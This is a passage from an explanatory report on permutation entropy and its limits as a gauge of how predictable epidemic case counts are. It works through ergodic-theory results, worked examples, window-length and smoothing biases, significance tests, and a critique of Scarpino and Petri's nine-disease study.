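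The relationship between entropy and Lyapunov exponents extends to systems with several variables, which have one exponent for each independent direction in which nearby states can move apart. The exponent is positive in directions that stretch. *Pesin's entropy formula on attractors with continuous invariant splittings* (Bai, Lin and Tian, 2026) sets out the two main results. Ruelle's inequality states that the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy is at most the sum of the positive exponents. Pesin's formula states that the two are equal, under stricter conditions. The version in *Measure theory through dynamical eyes* (2012) requires a smooth map with a smooth inverse and a derivative that varies regularly. It also requires the long-run distribution of states to have a density, which rules out distributions that concentrate on a set of zero volume.

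Many chaotic systems settle on such a thin set. According to Bai and colleagues, the formula then holds for exactly those distributions that are smooth along the stretching directions, called SRB measures after Sinai, Ruelle and Bowen. The logistic map shows how equality can fail. If it starts at exactly 0.75, it stays there, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75. That series has an entropy of 0, although any small gap between it and a nearby series still doubles at each step.

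The main difficulty for epidemics is that the formula concerns systems without chance. Cecconi and colleagues point out that a truly random process on a continuous scale has infinite Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, because finer measurement always reveals more new information. Infection and testing both involve chance, so an epidemic curve may have no Lyapunov exponents for its entropy to match.

Even in a chaotic system without noise, the Lyapunov exponent can be a poor guide to how predictable the quantity a forecaster cares about is. Cecconi and colleagues take a pair of variables that rotate regularly and let a logistic map push them with a strength of 0.00001. The combined system has an exponent of about ln 2. With an initial error of one ten-billionth, the formula gives about 33 steps before the error reaches 1. But the error in the rotating pair soon grows only with the square root of time,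 and takes something like ten billion steps to reach 1. They give the everyday example of weather, where forecasters can predict large-scale patterns about ten days ahead even though small-scale air movements become unpredictable much sooner. Regional case totals may be similar, since a forecaster can get them roughly right without knowing who will infect whom.

### From ordinal patterns to an entropy rate

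Ordinal patterns keep only the order of the values, but they can still recover the entropy rate because a long pattern narrows down each new value. With d = 3, the pattern shows only whether the last value is below, between or above two earlier ones, while with d = 1,000, its rank among 999 earlier values locates it quite precisely.

Amigó, Kennel and Kocarev illustrate this in *The permutation entropy rate equals the metric entropy rate* with coin tosses written as 0 and 1. They define the rank of a new toss as the number of tosses so far, including itself, that are no larger. After 0, 1, 0, another 0 has rank 3 and a 1 has rank 4, so the rank reveals the toss. The sequence of ranks therefore contains as much new information as the tosses.

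The permutation entropy rate is the value that H(d)/d approaches as d grows, where H(d) is the entropy of the patterns of length d before dividing by log(d!). Bandt, Keller and Pompe proved in 2002 that this rate equals the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy for a class of maps on an interval. Gutjahr and Keller (2018) restate the conditions in *Equality of Kolmogorov-Sinai and permutation entropy for one-dimensional maps*. The system must have one variable and a long-run distribution that does not change over time. The interval must also split into finitely many pieces, and within each piece the map must be continuous and either only rise or only fall. The logistic map meets these conditions with two pieces, since it rises up to 0.5 and falls after that.

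Later results relax these conditions in different ways:

- Gutjahr and Keller drop the requirement of continuity and allow infinitely many pieces, as long as one can list the pieces and their entropy is finite. Their result covers the Gauss function, which takes the fractional part of 1/x and has infinitely many falling pieces.
- Amigó and colleagues prove equality for systems with any finite number of variables, provided that they are ergodic, which means that one long enough series visits all states in their proper proportions. To do so they define the permutation entropy rate differently. They first round the values to a grid, then let the patterns grow infinitely long, and only then make the grid finer. *On the Relation of KS Entropy and Permutation Entropy* describes this as a qualitatively different concept from the original one. Amigó and colleagues conjecture that the two agree for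 the kinds of system found in nature.
- Keller and Sinn, whose results the same paper summarises, recover the Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy from ordinal patterns under much wider conditions, often from measurements of a single variable. Their method is to fix d, compute the entropy rate of the whole sequence of patterns, and then increase d. It takes account of which pattern follows which, unlike PE, which only counts how often each occurs.

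Even outside these cases, the permutation entropy rate of any map of one variable is at least as high as its Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy. A system with a low permutation entropy rate must therefore produce new information slowly, though a system with a high rate may also produce little. Tan and colleagues give the inequality as their reason for using permutation entropy as a proxy for predictability.

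### What is left at a pattern length of 3 or 4

The theorems concern an entropy rate in the limit of infinitely long patterns. In practice, the score uses patterns of length d from 3 to 6 and divides their entropy, H(d), by log₂(d!). Garland and colleagues call this range of d standard but say it mostly lacks formal justification. The logistic map's patterns are simple enough to compare the rate and the score exactly, with white noise as a reference.

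| d | Logistic map: H(d) in bits | Added by the last value | PE | White noise: H(d) in bits | Added by the last value | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 3 | 2.15 | 1.23 | 0.83 | 2.58 | 1.58 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.39 | 1.24 | 0.74 | 4.58 | 2.00 | 1 |

The logistic map's true entropy rate is 1 bit per step. The number of bits that each further value adds is close to that, at 1.24 for d = 4. The PE column keeps falling as d grows, because H(d) grows roughly in proportion to d while log₂(d!) grows faster than any multiple of d. With long enough patterns, PE approaches 0 for every system with a finite permutation entropy rate, however much new information the system produces. Dividing by log₂(d!) makes it easy to compare series at one value of d, but it removes the entropy rate, which the theorems are about. At d = 3 the logistic map has a PE of 0.83, the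 same as the invented town's ten weeks with late reports.

Estimating the rate itself would require very long series. The usual estimate is the entropy added by lengthening the pattern by one value. Politi (2016), in *Quantifying the dynamical complexity of time series*, tested it on chaotic systems whose true rates he knew. The estimate was about five times the true rate for one system at d = 10, and roughly two and a half times for another at d = 13. He attributes the excess to the fact that comparing each added value with all earlier ones also narrows down where those earlier values were, and this is included in the estimate as if it were new information. The excess shrinks slowly as d grows, while the number of possible patterns rises from 3.6 million at d = 10 to 6.2 billion at d = 13. Ten years of weekly case counts contain 520 values. *On the Relation of KS Entropy and Permutation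 Entropy* found slow convergence even for the logistic map, with a series of 100 million values.

Noise also makes the estimate worse. Amigó and colleagues added random errors to the logistic map, spread over a width of 0.1 on its scale from 0 to 1, and found that at d = 14 the noise masked nearly all of the map's own entropy. Rounding the values to steps of 0.2 before ranking them recovered much of it. Quintero-Quiroz, Pigolotti and colleagues (2015), in *Numerical and experimental study of the effects of noise*, varied the noise in simulations with 120 million values. With little noise, the entropy added by each further value eventually fell as d grew, but with a lot of noise it kept rising, as it does for white noise in the table. It also kept rising in their recordings of more than 100,000 intervals between sudden drops in a laser's brightness. The ordinal patterns in the laser data were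 still not equally common, so ordinal analysis could detect some regularity even though it could not measure an entropy rate. Epidemic studies can reasonably hope to detect regularity in the same way.

Noise remains a problem even though case counts are whole numbers. One theorem of Amigó and colleagues covers random processes with a finite set of possible values, and it does not require the noise to be small. But their proof relies on patterns long enough for practically every possible value to have occurred already, as 0 and 1 had in the coin example. For hospital admissions that range from 50 to 5,000, such patterns would have to be thousands of weeks long.

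The theorems also assume that the system's behaviour does not change over time, but an outbreak grows, peaks and ends, and vaccination can change a disease's whole course. *Order patterns, their variation and change points in financial time series* (Bandt, 2019) shows that the pattern frequencies require only that the series is ergodic and that the changes between values have a stable distribution, even if the level drifts. A single outbreak does not meet this weaker requirement either, because its changes are mostly positive before the peak and mostly negative after it.

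### Three series with misleading scores

Simple artificial series show how far the score can depart from forecast accuracy when the theorems do not apply.

The first is a random walk, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent random step. Suppose weekly admissions start at 1,000 and the steps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. With d = 3, the two steps are both up with probability 1/4 and both down with probability 1/4, and each of the four patterns in which the series changes direction has probability 1/8. This gives an H of 2.5 bits and a PE of 0.97, so the predictability score is only 0.03. For d = 4, the probabilities that Bandt lists give a PE of 0.94. But a forecast that repeats this week's admissions misses by 8 on average, which is less than 1%. A forecast based only on the starting value would miss by about 80 on average after a hundred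 weeks. The latest value is very informative, but ordinal patterns record only the order of values within a few weeks, not their level.

Random walks are a reasonable model of some real series. Bandt compared the length-4 patterns in 8,497 daily oil prices with those of a random walk and found little difference. He explains that if today's price change could be used to predict tomorrow's, speculators would bet on it until the connection disappeared. The score correctly reflects how hard it is to guess the next change, so it is useful for forecasting the direction of the price but not for estimating next week's approximate level.

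PE is even more misleading when counts fluctuate slightly around a constant level. If a large region averages 10,000 cases a week and the counts vary only by chance, as in a Poisson distribution, all six patterns are equally likely and PE is close to 1. Yet a forecast of 10,000 every week misses by only about 80 cases on average, or 0.8%. Weighting doesn't help, because large and small fluctuations are spread evenly over the six patterns, so WPE is also close to 1.

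The two examples come out in the wrong order if accuracy is measured relative to a baseline, to allow for the fact that any method looks good on a flat series. For the random walk, no forecast beats the baseline of repeating the last value, so the best possible error ratio is 1. For the flat series, repeating the last value copies that value's random error and misses by about 113 cases on average, so the constant forecast has a ratio of 0.71. The flat series has the higher PE and also the larger possible improvement over the baseline.

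PE can also make a series look more predictable than it is, as it does when an outbreak grows steadily. Suppose cases have risen every week and reached 1,000 this week. Forecasters expect growth of 30% a week but consider anything from 20% to 40% plausible. PE is 0 and the predictability score is 1, even though next week's count could plausibly be anywhere from 1,200 to 1,400.

| Weeks ahead | Forecast at 30% | Cases at 20% | Cases at 40% |
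|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,400 |
| 4 | 2,856 | 2,074 | 3,842 |
| 8 | 8,157 | 4,300 | 14,758 |

One week ahead, the forecast is off by at most 100 cases. Eight weeks ahead, the number of cases could be half the forecast or nearly double it. As with the two doubling times above, PE does not reflect how quickly an error in the growth rate builds up. The same PE of 0 goes with a good forecast for next week and a poor one for eight weeks ahead. It also doesn't indicate when the rise will end, which is often the most important question in an outbreak.

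### Why 1 − PE is not an upper limit on accuracy

Fano's inequality, the source of the true upper limit mentioned earlier, applies to a forecaster who has to name the next symbol from a finite list. If the list has k symbols and the forecaster is wrong a share e of the time, then

entropy rate ≤ H(e) + e × log₂(k − 1)

where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. The right-hand side is the most uncertainty that can remain for someone who errs that rarely. H(e) covers the question of whether the guess is right, and the other term covers which of the remaining k − 1 symbols is correct when it is wrong.

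For the clinic with its busy and quiet weeks, k is 2 and the last term is zero. With an entropy rate of 0.47 bits, no method can predict the label correctly more than 90% of the time, and repeating last week's label reaches that limit. With six possible symbols and an entropy rate of 1 bit, the limit is about 84%.

The formula 1 − PE does not follow from Fano's inequality, because the inequality uses the uncertainty of the next symbol given the past, while H(d) is the uncertainty of an entire pattern, including early values the forecaster has already seen. Subtracting a ratio of entropies from 1 also does not give the share of correct forecasts. In the clinic's case, this subtraction gives 0.53, but a simple rule forecasts correctly 90% of the time.

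The predictability score is not an upper limit on forecast accuracy, because a forecaster can do better than a low score would imply. White noise has a score of 0, but a forecaster who knows its typical level can guess whether the next value will be higher or lower than the current one and be right 75% of the time, by guessing "lower" after a high value and "higher" after a low one. The logistic map has a score of 0.17 at d = 3, but someone who knows its rule and measures the current value to within 0.001 can forecast the next one to within about 0.004.

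An analyst could correctly apply Fano's inequality to ordinal patterns by using the entropy that the last value adds. For white noise at d = 3 this is 1.58 bits, because the new value is equally likely to fall below, between or above the two earlier ones. The inequality then limits accuracy to one third, but this limit applies only to a forecaster who knows just which of the last two values was larger. Real forecasters also know how large the values were. The limit also covers only guesses of rank, while hospitals want to know how many patients to expect.

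## How is it estimated over rolling windows, and what can go wrong?

Epidemics change from season to season, and a single PE for a whole series averages over those changes. Analysts therefore usually compute PE over a window of observations, move the window forward and compute it again. The result is a new time series that tracks how regular the epidemic curve was in each window. Its values also depend on d, τ and N, and on how the analyst prepared the data, so some of its rises and falls would appear even if nothing about the disease had changed.

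### The procedure

1. Choose the pattern length d, the delay τ and the window length N.
2. Place the window on the first N observations.
3. Count the ordinal patterns inside the window.
4. Compute PE from their frequencies.
5. Record PE against the last date in the window.
6. Move the window forward by one observation and go back to step 3, until the window reaches the end of the series.

With d = 3 and τ = 1, an eight-week window fits into the town's ten weeks in three positions. Weeks 1 to 8 contain three growth patterns, one peak pattern and two decline patterns, so PE is 0.56. Weeks 2 to 9 contain two growth, one peak and three decline patterns, so PE is again 0.56. Weeks 3 to 10 contain one growth, one peak and four decline patterns, and PE falls to 0.48.

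Moving the window forward one week drops one pattern and adds one, so successive 52-week windows share 49 of their 50 patterns. One unusual week affects the results for a year. Ten years of weekly data give 469 windows, but only ten that don't overlap.

### Many patterns, few weeks

Longer patterns can capture more of a series' structure, but the number of possible patterns soon exceeds the number of weeks in the window. *A combinatorial view of stochastic processes* (2022) warns that pattern frequencies from short series are very sensitive to small changes in the counts. A longer window gives steadier frequencies but is more likely to mix periods in which the disease behaved differently.

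Analysts use several rules of thumb for the smallest acceptable window. The table gives the number of observations that each one requires.

| Rule | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than d! | 6 | 24 | 120 | 720 |
| At least (d + 1)! | 24 | 120 | 720 | 5,040 |
| More than 5 × d! | 30 | 120 | 600 | 3,600 |
| More than 10 × d! | 60 | 240 | 1,200 | 7,200 |
| 100 counts per pattern | 600 | 2,400 | 12,000 | 72,000 |

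Scarpino and Petri required only that each window be longer than d!. *Decreased Complexity in Alzheimer's Disease*, a brain-scanning study with 130 observations per series, used (d + 1)! as the minimum and therefore chose d = 4. Riedl and colleagues recommend 5 × d!.

A 52-week window meets that recommendation only at d = 3. At d = 4 it meets only the weakest rule, and at d = 5 it meets none of them. Getting 100 counts per pattern would take eleven and a half years of weekly data at d = 3 and nearly 1,400 years at d = 6. Bandt (2022), in *Statistics and modelling of order patterns in univariate time series*, advises against patterns longer than five values and series shorter than 200 observations. For weekly counts, 200 observations is almost four years, and few epidemic windows are that long.

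The rules are not strict limits. Cuesta-Frau, Murillo-Escobar and colleagues (2019), in *Embedded Dimension and Time Series Length*, note that no specific guidelines exist for choosing d, τ and N, and that PE can still be useful for short series. If an analyst uses the same settings for two series and only wants to know which is more regular, an error that affects both equally matters little.

Daily counts give seven times as many observations as weekly counts, but not seven times as much information about the epidemic. Neuder, Bradley and colleagues (2020) caution in *Detection of Local Mixing in Time-Series Data Using Permutation Entropy* that measuring too densely can cause problems. With daily case counts, the most obvious problem is the working week. Suppose infections are constant, but the health department always records 120, 110, 105, 100, 95, 60 and 50 cases from Monday to Sunday.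 Five of the seven three-day patterns are 3-2-1, one is 2-1-3 and one is 1-3-2, so PE is 0.44 and the predictability score is 0.56. This regularity is real and helps to forecast Saturday's count, but it comes from the health department's working hours.

One way around this is to set the delay τ to 7, so that each pattern compares the same weekday in successive weeks. Riedl and colleagues distinguish series that record a continuing process at a fixed rate from series in which each value is a new event, such as the interval between two heartbeats. Researchers mostly use τ = 1 for event series. For a fixed-rate series with a dominant cycle, Riedl and colleagues recommend a τ equal to the length of the cycle and a d above 3. For weekly counts of a yearly flu season, that means τ = 52 and d = 4, so a single pattern spans more than three years. Such patterns would compare one season with another,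 but a forecaster who wants to predict next week's cases needs to know how successive weeks are related. This is a good reason for the epidemic studies to use τ = 1 even though their counts come at a fixed rate.

### Taking the lowest entropy

For each series, Scarpino and Petri tried a wide range of values of d and kept the one with the lowest PE, which they regard as the conservative choice. They report similar findings when they also searched over τ or fixed both d and τ for all diseases.

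A short window can contain only a few of the possible long patterns, so dividing by log₂(d!) makes PE fall as d grows, and this search would always pick the longest pattern. To prevent this, Scarpino and Petri used Brandmaier's method of leaving out patterns that never occur in the window.

These patterns contribute nothing to H, so leaving them out matters only if the analyst also changes the denominator to log₂ k, where k is the number of different patterns that occur. The two denominators give the following results for the town's ten weeks.

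| d | Patterns in the window | Different patterns (k) | H in bits | H / log₂(d!) | H / log₂ k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 1.41 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 1.84 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 2.25 | 0.33 | 0.97 |

Dividing the entropy by log₂(d!) gives a value that keeps falling as d increases, but dividing it by log₂ k gives a value that is lowest at d = 3 and then rises, because long patterns in a short window are nearly all different. The search therefore stops at d = 3.

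Dividing by log₂ k causes problems if the analyst also does it when calculating the final value. A series that uses two patterns equally often gets a PE of 1, the same as white noise, instead of 0.39. An unbroken rise has k = 1, so the formula divides zero by zero. Scarpino and Petri write that they normalise by log(d!), which is consistent with using k only to choose d. They also checked that adding more data changed their estimate by less than 1%.

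One of the paper's reviewers objected that the lowest PE over many settings describes the most predictable way of sampling the series, not the series itself, and thought the paper should call its result an upper bound on predictability. This bound is the highest 1 − PE that any setting gives, and it does not limit how accurate a forecast can be. The reviewer gave the example of white noise in which every tenth value is exactly 0. Sampling every tenth value could then produce a constant sequence with a 1 − PE of 1, although nine in ten values are random.

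Scarpino and Petri replied that taking the minimum is a strength, because it identifies the block length at which to expect the most predictability. They also disputed the example, arguing that if the noise averages 0, a fixed value of 0 is as likely to be above its neighbours as below them, so the series should score the same as ordinary white noise. They expected a higher score only if the fixed value lay far outside the noise, such as 100 or −100, and supported this with simulations of 5,000 values. The reviewer was satisfied with the revised paper.

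The reply is right that the zeros make no difference when τ = 1, but the value 100 should make no difference either. It is always the highest value, it takes each position in a pattern equally often, and the other values are in random order. In a long series, all patterns of up to ten values are therefore equally common and PE is 1. The higher scores in the simulations may come from short windows or from the search over settings. The standard calculation also doesn't give the reviewer's score of 1. With d = 3 and τ = 10, one starting point in ten picks three fixed values and the other nine pick only noise, so the score is 0.01 if the analyst ranks ties by order of appearance. A forecaster could get every tenth value exactly right from a calendar while the score stays close to 0.

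The reviewer's general point holds even though the example is weak. A search over many settings also selects lucky results. If an analyst tries ten independent settings on pure noise, and each has a 5% chance of giving a score that looks significant, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. Riedl and colleagues also raise this multiple-testing problem. The search can also choose a different d for each disease, and PE values at different d are hard to compare. It is simpler to fix d = 3 and τ = 1 for every series and then check whether the conclusions hold at d = 4.

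### Scores that fall as the window grows

White noise should have a predictability score of 0, but in a finite window its patterns are never exactly equally common, so its score is above 0. Bandt shows that for nearly equal frequencies, H in natural units falls short of its maximum by about

(d!/2) × Σ (p(π) − 1/d!)²

where the sum runs over all patterns. For white noise at d = 3, the average of this sum is 0.567 divided by the number of patterns, which is N − 2. Multiplying by 3 gives a shortfall of 1.7/(N − 2), and dividing by ln 6 turns it into a score:

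average score of white noise ≈ 0.95/(N − 2)

The formula gives 0.12 for a ten-week window, 0.07 for 16 weeks and 0.02 for 52 weeks. Its value is too low for very short windows. A four-week window contains only two patterns, which are the same with probability 1/12, so the exact average is 0.65, while the formula gives 0.47.

If patterns were independent draws, the numerator would be 1.4 instead of 0.95. Overlap makes the frequencies steadier because it rules out some repetitions, such as a peak directly following another peak. Little and Kane (2017), in *Variance of permutation entropy and the influence of ordinal pattern selection*, found more generally that letting patterns overlap reduces the variance of PE.

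The window has a much larger effect on a smooth wave. Suppose cases rise for 26 weeks, fall for 26 weeks and repeat this cycle without noise. The table compares this wave's score with that of white noise for windows that begin at the start of the rise.

| Window length in weeks | White noise, average score | Smooth wave, score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 16 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 26 | 0.04 | 1 |
| 30 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
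| 40 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 52 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 104 | 0.01 | 0.54 |

The score is 1 as long as the window contains only the rise. Once the window covers both halves of the wave, growth and decline each account for about half of the patterns, which gives a PE of about ln 2/ln 6 = 0.39 and a score of 0.61. The patterns at the turning points lower the score a little further. An uneven split gives a higher score, which can reach 0.69 if the curve rises for a quarter of the window and declines for the rest.

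In both series the score falls as the window grows, even though the rules generating each series stay the same. Scarpino and Petri found that scores also fell with length in real disease data, so the question there is how much of the fall these two effects don't explain.

The score from a fixed-length window also changes with the shape of the wave. In a ten-week window, it is 1 during the rise, drops to 0.46 as the window passes over the peak, and returns to 1 during the decline. A plot over several years makes the epidemic appear to become unpredictable twice a year. A window that covers one or more whole cycles avoids most of this problem, which favors 52 weeks for a disease with one season a year. For a disease with major epidemics every two or three years, a 52-week window can still fall mostly on a rise or mostly on a decline.

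Finite windows also lower the estimated PE of series that have real structure. Bandt simulated 100,000 random walks at each of several lengths, with d = 4. The true PE is 0.94, but the average estimate was 0.90 from 100 values, 0.92 from 200 and 0.93 from 800. The error halves when the length doubles, which suggests correcting the estimate by doubling it and subtracting the estimate from series half as long. For 200 values, this gives 2 × 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.94, the true value. The correction assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout, so it is of little use for a window that contains a single outbreak.

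*An Improved Bayesian Permutation Entropy Estimator* (Blanks, Brown and colleagues, 2024) presents another method, designed for short medical recordings. It starts from a prior, an assumption about which PE values are likely, and updates it with the pattern counts to give a range of plausible values as well as a single estimate. In tests on stretches of 10 to 50 observations with d = 5 and 6, its errors were 13% to 64% smaller than those of the best existing method. With so few observations, though, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and there is no established prior for a new outbreak. There is also less need for such a method at d = 3.

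### Telling a change from chance

Since noise gets a positive score, an analyst needs to know how high a score must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. For d = 3, Bandt uses a quantity z, which is the number of patterns times the shortfall of H from its maximum, using natural logarithms. The probability that white noise gives a z at least this large is about e^(−2z/3). He checked this formula against 100,000 simulated series at each length from 200 to 800 values, so it is only approximate for shorter windows.

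In a 52-week window, noise gives a score of 0.03 or more about 17% of the time, 0.05 or more about 5%, and 0.10 or more about 0.3%. At d = 4, the score that noise reaches 5% of the time in the same window rises to about 0.12, so the extra patterns make weak structure harder to detect. Bandt notes that an earlier test used the wrong reference distribution, partly because it ignored the correlations between pattern frequencies.

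The formula assumes that there are no ties and that every pattern counts equally. For small counts, or for WPE, shuffling the observed values is more flexible. Sen, Che-Castaldo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting stochasticity in population time series using a non-parametric test*, use shuffling to test whether an animal population is more predictable than white noise. The analyst computes the WPE of the series, shuffles the values many times, and counts how often a shuffled series has a WPE as low as the real one. Shuffling keeps the same values, so a spike or a large number of zeros also lowers the entropy of the shuffled series, which makes the analyst less likely to mistake either for structure.

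Sen and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it detects structure where it exists. Power was close to 100% for chaotic or periodic populations with at least 30 time steps. The test could succeed on series as short as ten years if they had an apparent trend. For populations that fluctuate around an equilibrium, power was only about 10%, however long the series. They also applied the test to records of 932 species. Series that were longer than 30 steps and indistinguishable from white noise were most common among mammals, at 28%, compared with 16% for insects and birds and 11% for bony fishes.

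The result for equilibrium populations matches the earlier example of a large region with steady case counts, which is easy to forecast despite its high PE. A series that fails the test may therefore still be easy to forecast. Most outbreaks of reasonable size will pass, because any clear rise and fall differs from a random order of the same weeks, so passing is only weak evidence that an outbreak is predictable.

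Rolling windows raise a different question, which is whether two windows differ from each other by more than chance. Comparing their PE values can miss a complete reversal, because a window of pure growth and one of pure decline both have a PE of 0. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the pattern frequencies themselves. If P and Q are the frequencies in the two windows, and M is their average, then

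divergence = H(M) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

The divergence is 0 if the patterns occur in the same proportions in both windows, and 1 bit if the windows have no pattern in common. It is 1 bit for the windows of growth and decline, because H(P) and H(Q) are 0 and M is an even mix of two patterns.

Two windows from an unchanging series also differ somewhat by chance, and Scarpino and Petri estimated how much by simulation. They fitted a multinomial distribution to the pattern frequencies, which treats each pattern as an independent draw. They then drew simulated windows from it, computed the divergences between them, and compared the observed divergence with the simulated ones. By this test, the fluctuations in Texas measles before vaccination were larger than expected by chance (p < 0.001).

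The test's weakness is that it treats the patterns as independent draws. In an epidemic curve, growth tends to follow growth, so the patterns come in long runs and their frequencies vary more between windows than the simulation allows. For the 26-week wave above, about one in three ten-week windows contains only growth. If the patterns were independent draws with the same overall frequencies, only about one window in 350 would. The test would therefore detect a change in a wave that never changes. The effect is smaller over 52 weeks, but Bandt's results for a random walk imply that the frequency of 1-2-3 still has a variance two thirds larger than independent draws would give. The p-value for measles is thus probably too small, although the fluctuations may still be real. A better simulation would preserve the probability that each pattern follows another.

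Ricci and Perinelli (2022), in *Estimating Permutation Entropy Variability via Surrogate Time Series*, observe that most studies of changes in PE don't address whether the changes are statistically significant. They suspect this is mainly because the uncertainty of PE is hard to assess from a single series. They estimate that uncertainty by generating surrogate series, which are artificial series modelled on the original. Perinelli and Ricci (2025) then compared segments of brain recordings to check whether volunteers who were supposed to be resting stayed in the same state.

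An estimate of PE's standard deviation matters more for structured series than for white noise, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/T for white noise, where T is the length of the series, but only to 1/√T for other processes. In Bandt's simulations with d = 4, the PE of a random walk of 100 values had a standard deviation of 0.03. The PE values of two such walks would differ by more than about 0.08 one time in twenty, even though the same process generated both.

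### How smoothing lowers entropy

Health agencies often publish seven-day averages, and modellers smooth noisy signals before using them. Dávalos, Jabloun and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Linear Filter Preprocessing in the Interpretation of Permutation Entropy*, worked out how much this lowers PE. They studied linear filters, which replace each value with a weighted sum of values around it. A moving average is the simplest kind. For d = 3 and normally distributed data, the frequency of the pattern 1-2-3 is

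p(1-2-3) = (1/π) × arcsin(½ × √((1 − ρ₂)/(1 − ρ₁)))

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between values one and two steps apart. The pattern 3-2-1 has the same frequency, and the other four share the rest equally.

In white noise both correlations are 0 and the formula gives a frequency of 1/6. A three-week moving average of white noise has ρ₁ = 2/3 and ρ₂ = 1/3, because averages one week apart share two of their three weeks and averages two weeks apart share one. The frequency is then 1/4, the same as for a random walk, and PE falls from 1 to 0.97. A longer moving average gives the same result at d = 3. Applying the three-week average a second time raises the frequency to 1/3 and lowers PE to 0.87. Smoothing therefore raises the predictability score of pure noise from 0 to 0.03 after one pass and to 0.13 after two.

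Dávalos and colleagues conclude that every linear filter has its own highest possible PE, whatever data go into it. They confirmed their formulas on simulated series of 100,000 values, including non-normal noise. Edthofer and Körner (2024), in *The Filtering Effect on Simulated Signals*, also found that PE falls as filtering gets stronger. An analyst can allow for this effect by smoothing white noise in the same way and using its PE, instead of 1, as the reference, so that any further drop comes from the data.

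Part of the gain in predictability from smoothing is real, but it applies to the average, not the weekly count. Next week's three-week average is easier to forecast than next week's count because two of the three weeks are already known. A hospital needs the count, and smoothing doesn't help forecast it if the series is white noise.

### What a forecaster has on the day

PE is easy to compute for the latest window. *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning*, a review of entropy methods, notes that it can be computed almost in real time because the calculation doesn't require knowing the range of the data. But a forecaster working during an outbreak doesn't have the same data as a historian studying it afterward.

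A retrospective analysis can centre the window on the week of interest, with half of it covering later weeks, but a forecaster has only a trailing window, which ends at the current week. If an epidemic changes its behaviour, it takes about six months for half of the patterns in a trailing 52-week window to come from the new phase. A ten-week window reacts faster but has the larger errors described above. Smoothing with a centred average has the same problem, because it uses weeks that the forecaster hasn't seen yet.

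The latest counts are also incomplete. Suppose cases have risen for ten weeks, but reporting delays make weeks 9 and 10 each look lower than the week before. The window then contains six patterns of growth, a false peak and a false decline, and its score is 0.59. Once the missing reports arrive, the score for the same ten weeks is 1. A study that computes scores from the final counts therefore makes the score look more reliable than it would have been at the time. To test the score's use in forecasting, researchers need the counts as they stood on each forecast date.

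The choice of settings can also leak information from the future. Another reviewer of Scarpino and Petri's paper pointed out that nobody knows the best d and τ for an emerging outbreak in advance, and that values chosen from past data may not suit the next outbreak if the virus mutates or people's contacts change. Scarpino and Petri agreed that historical data cannot guarantee the right d for future outbreaks. A forecaster can avoid this leak by fixing d, τ and N before the season starts, but must then give up the search for the lowest entropy.

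## What did the study of nine diseases find?

Scarpino and Petri computed predictability scores for nine infectious diseases from more than 25 years of weekly case counts. They concluded that most single outbreaks should be predictable, but that accurate forecasts beyond one outbreak may be impossible because the way a disease spreads keeps changing. Each step of this argument needs checking separately, because a disease whose spread never changed would have produced some of the same results.

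### The data and the windows

Eight of the diseases are chlamydia, gonorrhoea, hepatitis A, influenza, measles, mumps, polio and whooping cough. US states report them to a national surveillance system, and the study took weekly counts for each state from Project Tycho, which digitises old disease records. The ninth is dengue, for which the study used counts from Puerto Rico compiled by a federal forecasting project.

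In their 2017 preprint, Scarpino and Petri used Zika in Colombia and Mexico instead of dengue. A reviewer noticed that Zika's score seemed to peak at a certain series length and then drop sharply. Scarpino and Petri replaced Zika with dengue because the Zika data covered a single outbreak in whole countries, which made it hard to compare with the other diseases.

They set the windows in three ways.

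| Analysis | Data | Windows |
|---|---|---|
| Changes over time | Measles in Texas, then in all states | 52 weeks |
| Scores over the length of an outbreak | All nine diseases | 1,000 random starting weeks per series, with lengths up to about 100 weeks |
| Scores over decades | All nine diseases | Each whole series as one window |

They told the reviewers that they used different windows to show that the findings did not depend on the choice of window. Their descriptions of the windows differ slightly. The 52-week windows overlap in the article but not in the reply to the reviewers, and the shortest random window is 10 weeks in the main text but 2 weeks in a figure caption.

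The 1,000 windows with random starts provide less independent evidence than 1,000 separate windows would, because most of them share weeks with many others. Twenty-five years is about 1,300 weeks, which is enough for only 81 separate windows of 16 weeks, or 13 of 100 weeks.

### Texas measles

The PE of the Texas measles series was sometimes close to that of white noise and sometimes close to that of a slightly noisy sine wave. In the preprint, Scarpino and Petri called the low-entropy periods predictable and the high-entropy periods unpredictable. In the published article, they went further, writing that forecasts from disease models should be accurate when entropy is low, and that statistical forecasts, which use only past counts, should do better than those models when entropy is high.

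Xu and colleagues reproduce the figure but interpret the high-entropy periods in almost the opposite way, as times when forecasts based only on the statistics of the series may do poorly. PE cannot settle this disagreement because it reflects how irregular the order of the counts is, not whether a model with outside information, such as the number of births, could forecast them better.

The swings in measles PE could also occur without any change in the disease itself. Suppose a disease always follows the same rules and causes a large epidemic every second year. A 52-week window over an epidemic year contains a long rise and a long decline, so its PE is low. A window over a quiet year contains small counts whose order varies by chance, so its PE is high.

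### Longer series, lower scores

The score fell as the windows grew for all nine diseases, at a rate that differed by disease. Xu and colleagues describe the curves as close to 1 for the shortest windows, then falling quickly and levelling off. Longer whole series also scored lower, with a different slope for each disease.

For windows of 16 weeks, Scarpino and Petri used an analysis of variance, which divides the variation in the scores among its possible sources. The sum of squares, a measure of variation, was 98.2 for the nine diseases and 94.7 for the 54 places. Since there are far more places than diseases, the fair comparison is per degree of freedom, which gives 12.3 for disease and 1.8 for place. Disease therefore mattered much more than place. Both effects had p-values below 0.001, but these are too small if the analysis counted overlapping windows as independent.

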